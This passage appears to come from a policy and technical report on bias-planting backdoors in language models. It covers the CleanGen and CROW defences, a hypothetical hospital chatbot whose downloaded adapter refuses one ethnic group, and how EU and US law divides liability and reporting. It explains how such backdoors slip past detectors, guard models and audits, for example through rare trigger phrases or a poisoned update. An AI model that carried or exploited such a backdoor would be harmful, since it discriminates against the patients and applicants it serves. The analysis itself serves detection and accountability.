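CleanGen, the other defence in the table, leaves the suspect model unchanged and corrects its output as it writes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, start from the observation that a backdoored model gives the attacker's preferred words a much higher probability than other models do. The suspect proposes a few tokens at a time, and a reference model calculates how probable it finds each one. The suspicion score of a token is

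s = P<sub>suspect</sub>(token) ÷ P<sub>reference</sub>(token)

If s is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice, and the suspect model continues from there. For example, if the suspect gives an insult a probability of 60% and the reference gives it 1%, s is 60 and CleanGen replaces the insult. If the suspect gives a mildly critical word 60% and the reference gives it 10%, s is 6 and the word stays. Because no probability exceeds 100%, CleanGen can never replace a word to which the reference gives more than 5%. It would therefore miss a slant built entirely from words that an unbiased model might also choose.

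In practice, the planted slants were not that subtle. In Li and colleagues' tests, CleanGen cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor from 35% to 2%, of an attack that promoted a brand from 20% to zero, and of the backdoor that needs two topics in one conversation from 65% to 2%. On harmless requests it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. Das and colleagues' results are equally good. Negativity was close to the clean model's for all five methods, and there was no real loss of general knowledge.

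Their test favoured CleanGen, however, because the reference model was the original Llama-2 from which they had made the backdoored versions. An owner who has a trusted copy of the original could use that instead. CleanGen is worth using only if the suspect model can do something the trusted one can't, for instance because somebody has fine-tuned it for medical advice. The reference model will then assign a low probability to some legitimate specialist words too, and CleanGen may replace them. Neither study tested this on a specialist chatbot.

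The reference model can have a backdoor of its own, as long as the same attacker hasn't poisoned both models. When Li and colleagues used reference models with backdoors, attacks on the suspect model still succeeded no more than 5% of the time. But it is hard to guarantee that the two models weren't poisoned by the same attacker, because many models learn from the same public datasets or from one another's answers. If the two models share a bias, whether an attacker planted it or both learned it from ordinary prejudice on the web, they give the biased words similar probabilities and the score stays near one.

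Running two models takes about twice the memory, and generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average. The backdoor stays in the suspect model's weights, so anyone who copies the model and runs it without CleanGen gets the biased answers again.

### Which attitude to restore

CROW's training objective rewards consistent internal states but doesn't specify what attitude the model should express toward a politician. The defender therefore can't use the objective to tell when the bias is gone, and training can push the model past its original attitude. Das and colleagues report this over-correction in models that attackers had tried to make more positive. After the composite attack, CROW raised average negativity from 0.11 or 0.12 to 0.14 or 0.15, slightly above the clean model's 0.13.

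Das and colleagues suggest that the planted praise was so weak that removing it overshot. The difference is small, at most 0.2 points on the judge's ten-point scale, and their detailed results point to another explanation. In the simpler version of the attack, most of the rise came from abortion, where negativity went from 0.13 to 0.18. The attack had not made the model more positive on that topic, so there was no praise to remove. The change may be a side effect of CROW, and applying CROW to the clean model would test this.

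The defender wants to restore the model's earlier attitude, but knows what that was only if somebody kept the original weights or at least the original model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Someone who downloads a model from a malicious builder has neither, and an unbiased version may never have existed. They can see that CROW has changed the model's answers about a politician, but not whether it has changed them too little or too much.

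Other removal methods have the same difficulty. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) merge the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset, and add evidence to the prompt that contradicts what the suspect model has learned. They report cutting attack success by up to 98% while keeping more than 90% accuracy on clean data. Contradictory evidence works well when the backdoor makes a model give a wrong label or state a false fact. But if the backdoor makes the model too critical of a politician, evidence for the opposite view could make the answer too favourable.

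A record of the original model's answers would show how it responded before the backdoor was added, but not whether those answers were fair. The clean Alpaca model's answers were much more favourable to Biden than to Trump, and removing the backdoor perfectly would restore that difference. A developer who wants even-handed answers has to define "even-handed" and train the model towards that definition, which is more a policy decision than a security one.

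Planted refusals are easier in this respect because the defender doesn't need the original model to know what to aim for. If a medical chatbot refuses questions from South Asian patients that it answers for everyone else, the refusal rate should be made the same for both groups, and a matched-prompt test can show whether it is.

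## Who is answerable in health care, hiring, finance and online platforms

A backdoored model usually passes through several organisations before it harms anyone. Each has some of the information needed to find the backdoor, and the law does not always place the heaviest duties on the one that knows most. There is no publicly known court or regulatory ruling on a backdoor that causes bias, so lawyers can only apply general rules.

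### A hospital and a downloaded adapter

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot for patients, based on an open model. To improve its medical answers, the IT staff add a free adapter from a model-sharing site. The uploader trained the adapter on doctor-patient conversations from a data supplier. Another company's guard model screens the questions and answers. Patients give their age, sex and ethnicity at the start. The chatbot refuses 23% of harmless questions from one ethnic group and 2% of everyone else's. Al Mamun and colleagues measured the 23% rate in their medical chatbot.

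The adapter itself does not show whether the uploader planted the refusals or trusted a dataset that someone else had poisoned.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Who wrote each conversation | Whether refusals cluster around one group |
| Builder of the original model | How it trained its own model, but nothing about later adapters | Its own model's refusals by group |
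| Adapter uploader | All the data and settings used for the adapter | The model's refusals with and without the adapter |
| Hospital | Who uploaded the adapter, what patients complain about, and what the logs contain | The same, and the refusals of real patients |
| Moderation vendor | How it trained its guard model | Whether the guard causes any of the refusals |

The guard model would probably not raise an alarm, because it looks for harmful text and a polite refusal is harmless.

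The hospital is in a better position than most auditors, because it can switch the adapter off. That gives it a version of the same model from before the suspected tampering. It could ask 100 questions as a member of each group, with and without the adapter. If the refusal rates are 23% and 2% with the adapter, and 2% for both groups without it, the adapter's effect on the gap is

(23% − 2%) − (2% − 2%) = 21 percentage points

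This test requires no training data or knowledge of how to inspect weights. The hospital could also find the problem in its logs by counting refusals by ethnicity. If the chatbot gets 5,000 questions a month and 200 come from the affected group, it refuses about 46 of those 200 and 96 of the other 4,800. The group then asks 4% of the questions but gets about a third of the refusals.

### The AI Act: which duties, and from when

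Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including systems for screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients, but it does not list systems for moderating posts. Many AI systems in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices, are also high-risk (Annex I). The hospital's chatbot could fall into either category if it triages patients or helps to diagnose them, but it may fall into neither if it only gives general information.

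The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installs its chatbot in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt indefinitely.

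The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or markets it under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it. The provider has the heavier duties, and a hospital may become one without intending to. Under Article 25, in the European Commission's current text, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes over the provider's duties. A hospital that adds a medical adapter to a general chatbot and uses the result for triage would probably take on those duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how to divide responsibility.

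The previous provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This duty does not apply if the previous provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The July amendment made breaches punishable by fines.

The uploader knows most about the adapter but has almost no duties towards the hospital under the Act's provisions on suppliers and general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access, but Article 25 exempts people who publish free, open-source components. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says only that the Act should encourage them to document their work. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, but an adapter is unlikely to count as one. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification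 of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one third of the computing used for the original model, and training an adapter usually takes far less.

### Data, poisoning and daily use

Article 10, also in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to track where their training data came from, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. If the hospital counts as the provider, it has to do this for conversations it has never seen. A strict reading would rule out any adapter whose maker won't disclose the training data, while a looser one would let the hospital rely on tests of the finished system. No regulator has said which reading applies.

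Article 15, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The words "where appropriate" are open to dispute because the available detectors miss many backdoors. It is also unclear whether an adapter's maker is an "unauthorised third party" if the hospital chose to install the adapter.

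*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets these provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. A bias backdoor barely disrupts average performance, so a provider could truthfully declare high accuracy for a system that fails one group. But Article 15 also requires consistent performance, and a chatbot is inconsistent if it refuses to help a patient because of their ethnicity.

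If another company remains the provider, the hospital has only a deployer's duties. Article 26, as published on the European Commission's website, requires it to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 26 does not require deployers to inspect weights or training data.

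Other EU laws already cover part of the case. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans ethnic discrimination in health care, employment and services, and does not require proof of intent. Once a patient presents facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to show that there was none, which would be hard if its logs showed that the chatbot mainly refused patients from one ethnic group.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient whose health suffers because of defective software can claim damages without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. An attacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, not discrimination as such, and it exempts free software supplied outside a commercial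 activity.

### Moderation under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, already in force, regulates how online platforms moderate posts. A platform that removes a post must tell its author why and whether it used automated tools. Except on the smallest platforms, the author has at least six months to appeal free of charge, and the platform may not use automated tools alone to decide the appeal. The author can also take the dispute to an independent body.

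People who reported a post have the same right of appeal if the platform leaves it up. This matters for backdoors like BadFair, which let abuse through. A human reviewer who sees the abusive post would probably overturn the classifier's decision, whatever trigger the post contains. But each appeal corrects only one decision, and the platform would discover a pattern only if it compared overturned decisions by the group the posts concerned.

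These duties fall on the platform, even if it buys its classifier from a vendor. The platform therefore needs a contract that lets it test the classifier and find out when the vendor retrains it. In the *Rapid Poison* experiment, a single poisoned update made a guard model flag most harmless questions on a chosen subject, so testing once at purchase would not be enough.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks every year, including risks to the right not to suffer discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems and deliberate manipulation of the service contribute to these risks, reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. Under the EU's July amendment, these assessments and audits are the starting point for checking whether AI systems embedded in such platforms comply with the AI Act.

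The Act also requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. These rates are averages, so they can hide a backdoor that affects one group. The risk assessment may be more useful because it can cover who supplied the classifier and its data.

Users in the United States have much weaker rights against platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post and what the platforms remove.

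### American law on patients, job applicants and borrowers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. Its ban on race discrimination is based on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, and some courts apply the same limit to section 1557. A patient whom the chatbot refused could therefore have difficulty suing the hospital, because the hospital did not know about the refusals.

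A 2024 federal rule tried to close part of this gap by requiring hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use traits such as race, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The hospital's chatbot asks for ethnicity, so the hospital could hardly claim it had no reason to check. It might argue, however, that a chatbot for patients does not support clinical decisions.

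In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans intentional discrimination. It also bans practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary for the business. An employer could not use that defense for a backdoor that makes a hiring model reject members of a protected group. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate exclusion, but an executive order cannot repeal the statute, and rejected applicants can still sue.

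Applicants may also be able to sue the software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling applicant-screening software had acted as the employers' agent. That case concerns alleged ordinary bias, not a backdoor, but if the theory holds, a vendor whose screener contained a backdoor might be directly liable to applicants.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. If a backdoored model rejected an applicant because of a trigger, and the lender's explanation software attributed the decision to a short credit history, the lender would send a notice that looks complete but gives a false reason. If the applicant disputed it, someone might re-examine the file, which is one of the few ways an individual complaint could expose a backdoor. It is disputed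 whether unequal effect alone violates the Act, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to end claims on that basis under its rules.

### Medical devices, bank models and NIST

If the hospital's chatbot is intended to diagnose or treat patients, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a medical device, but a chatbot that only gives general health information may not count as one. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices and asks manufacturers how well a device performs for different groups of patients. Both points are relevant to the backdoor, but such guidance is not binding.

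Bank regulators have long expected banks to validate their models, including those they buy. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for independent review and continued monitoring. Monitaur, which sells software for AI oversight, writes that newer guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, a lender would have to look elsewhere for standards on a chatbot that advises borrowers, though credit laws still apply to the chatbot.

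The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues imposes no duties. It provides common terms and classes backdoor poisoning as an attack on a model's integrity, which treats it as a security problem rather than a fairness problem. In court, a patient's lawyer could still use the taxonomy to show that the hospital should have known about the risk by 2025, though the hospital's lawyer could reply that it also describes the limits of existing defences.

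### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado's law is the most detailed on how to divide responsibility. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and some other services. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

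In Al Mamun and colleagues' experiment, a résumé screener's refusal to summarise a résumé turned into a rejection. The Colorado law requires an employer using such a screener to tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what role the software played. On request, the employer must also identify the software and its version, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. A reviewer who read the résumé would see that the software had never summarised it. Developers must tell employers about material updates, and both must keep records for three years. An investigator could use these records to find out when the rejections began and which version caused them.

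If the applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court divides responsibility between the developer and the employer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the employer used the software as intended. The law voids any contract clause that makes one of them pay for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's own requirements. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

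Under the law, someone who makes a component does not count as a developer if the component ends up in a decision tool without that person's actual knowledge. This exception protects people who share useful tools in good faith, but it would also cover an attacker who uploads a poisoned adapter and never learns who installed it. The state would have to pursue that attacker under other laws.

The law does not treat content moderation as a consequential decision, and it excludes chatbots whose makers neither intend nor permit their use in such decisions. Its main provisions do not apply to devices under FDA oversight or, except in employment, to hospitals and other bodies covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA. The exemption for hospitals does not cover the section on sharing fault, but it does cover the definitions that section relies on, so the section's effect on our hospital is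 unclear.

Illinois and Texas differ on whether discrimination by AI must be intentional to be illegal. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. A Texas law that took effect the same month bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and states that an unequal effect alone does not prove intent.

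### Moderation models for medicine, finance and law

General guard models can miss harmful requests phrased in technical language. *ExpGuard* gives the example of asking how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misleading someone. The researchers trained a guard on such cases in finance, medicine and law. On a test set of 2,275 expert-labelled examples, it beat an earlier model, WildGuard, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

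*ExpGuard* also shows how long a moderation vendor's supply chain can be. The team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, then had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them and two other models write responses. Public collections of chatbot conversations and earlier safety datasets supplied 36,746 of the 56,653 training examples. Three commercial models assigned the labels, and the team kept an example only if at least two of them chose the same category of harm. Experts checked the test set, but not every training example.

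The vote makes it harder for one faulty model to corrupt the labels, and the team chose models from different companies to avoid shared mistakes. The vote protects less against tampering with the text itself, because a poisoned example can have a correct label. Under Article 10, a provider that uses such a guard in a high-risk system might have to trace the data back through all these sources.

Specialist guards could also discriminate in ways that general ones would not. If a medical guard learned to flag harmless questions about sickle cell disease, most of the refusals would affect people of African descent, even though the guard had no data on patients' ethnicity. A hospital that finds unequal refusals should therefore repeat its test with the guard switched off, to see whether the guard or the chatbot is causing them.

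### Intent or effect

The case for judging the hospital by intent is that it did not choose to refuse anyone and was itself sabotaged. If only the effect mattered, a hospital that tested carefully would be as liable as one that never tested. Hospitals might also have less reason to report a backdoor, because doing so would amount to admitting liability.

The first argument for judging by effect is that a patient refused help because of ethnicity is harmed just as much when the hospital meant well. The attacker will often be anonymous or abroad, so if liability required the attacker's intent, patients would usually have nobody to claim from. The hospital also chose the adapter and benefited from it, while the patient had no say in the choice.

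American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from unequal effect, and backdoors don't fit neatly into either category. Effects-based claims normally concern a neutral rule that happens to exclude one group more than others, whereas the planted rule singles out a group. It would plainly be intentional discrimination if the hospital had written it, but a court seems unlikely to attribute the attacker's purpose to a hospital that knew nothing about it. If staff see the figures and leave the adapter running, however, the continued refusals are the hospital's own decision.

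Splitting liability into separate questions makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The effect of the refusals is a good reason to make the hospital stop them and compensate patients, while fault is a better basis for penalties and for dividing the cost among the companies involved. Colorado's rule divides the cost by relative fault, but only among parties that the law can reach.

### Whether a passed audit shows due care

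A company that passes a recognised fairness audit can say that it did what experts advise. The law does not usually require companies to do what is impossible, and even specialised detectors missed most classifiers backdoored with BadFair. Companies would also have less reason to pay for an audit if passing it did not help their defence.

New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited every year by comparing selection rates across sexes and ethnic groups. A backdoor can be designed to pass this audit, because one triggered by a rare secret phrase would leave those rates almost unchanged.

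A passed audit should count as evidence only to the extent that it could have found the problem. An audit could have found the hospital's problem, because 40 matched pairs of prompts would usually reveal the gap. Asking 40 questions as a member of each of 20 ethnic groups takes only 800 answers, so a hospital that relied on a general medical benchmark instead would have a weak defence. If a secret phrase triggered the bias, no reasonable number of matched prompts would have helped, and a court would have to look at other precautions, such as where the hospital got the adapter and whether it recorded the version.

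Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, testing for bias is relevant evidence, as are its quality, scope and recency and what the employer did about the results. Texas gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing, including adversarial testing. Neither state has applied its rule to a backdoor.

### Duties without access

Many deployers use a chatbot through an online service and cannot see its weights or training data. They argue that a duty to rule out backdoors would make them guarantee someone else's work. Small clinics could not afford specialists, and might give up useful tools or sign compliance forms that mean little. On this view, the duty belongs to the companies that have the data and can spread the cost of testing over all their customers.

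The opposing argument is that only the deployer sees what happens to its own patients or applicants. A model builder can't know that one hospital's chatbot refuses a particular group, especially if the hospital has added an adapter. Deployers also choose their suppliers, and without a duty to check, they would have little reason to prefer a supplier that documents its data over an anonymous upload.

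Both arguments are sound, but for different tasks. Any deployer can compare refusals between groups, since this only requires asking the model questions. Only those who have the weights can reasonably be expected to inspect them, which in our case includes the hospital because it downloaded the adapter. Whoever trained on the data should check it. A deployer that lacks access can still ask for a contract that provides test results and notice of updates, although a small clinic may have little bargaining power with a large vendor.

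Privacy law has been an obstacle to checking real users' outcomes, because the EU gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health. Article 4a, which the EU added to the AI Act in July 2026, lets deployers process such data for bias checks under strict conditions, but does not require them to run the checks. One condition is that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. A matched-prompt test uses invented patients, so it needs no sensitive data. The hospital would need the new permission mainly to count refusals of real patients.

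### Discrimination or security incident

The hospital's backdoor is both a breach of group fairness and the result of an attack. Patients and equality bodies need to know about the refusals, and security agencies and other users of the adapter need to know about the tampering. The adapter could stay online if the case is treated only as discrimination, but if it is treated only as a security incident, the hospital might remove the adapter without ever contacting the patients who were refused.

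The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), such an infringement counts as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

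| Rule | What must be reported | Who must be told | Would the hospital's case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Serious incidents, including large-scale infringements of fundamental rights | A national authority, normally within 15 days | Possibly, if the chatbot is high-risk and the scale is large enough |
| EU cybersecurity directive NIS2 | Significant incidents, such as severe disruption of services | National cybersecurity authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours | Doubtful, because the chatbot keeps working for most patients |
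| US health-privacy law HIPAA | Exposure of patients' health information | The patients and the federal government | No, unless the adapter also leaked data |

Banks' reporting duties are similarly divided. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that banks report major technology incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the same approach for other sectors with equivalent reporting rules. A bank that found a backdoor in its credit model might therefore have to report different aspects of it to two authorities.

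The draft's wording also leaves a gap for backdoors that builders plant themselves, because it describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and these deviations are planned. The term "malfunction" fits better because it includes any failure to perform as the technical documentation states, and the documentation is unlikely to mention the backdoor. A malicious builder will not report itself, so the authorities would depend on deployers for reports.

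Many IT departments would start by deleting the adapter, which could destroy the best evidence. Under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The draft lists software updates and changed log files as possible examples. If the hospital counts as the provider, it should take the chatbot out of service and keep a copy of the model, the adapter and the logs.

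Refusals may also fall below the large-scale threshold when they are spread across many organisations that installed the same adapter. Forty-six refusals a month at one hospital may not count as large-scale, but 200 hospitals with similar numbers would together have more than 9,000. Each hospital could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, and none of the rules in the table requires it to warn the others or the site that hosts the adapter.
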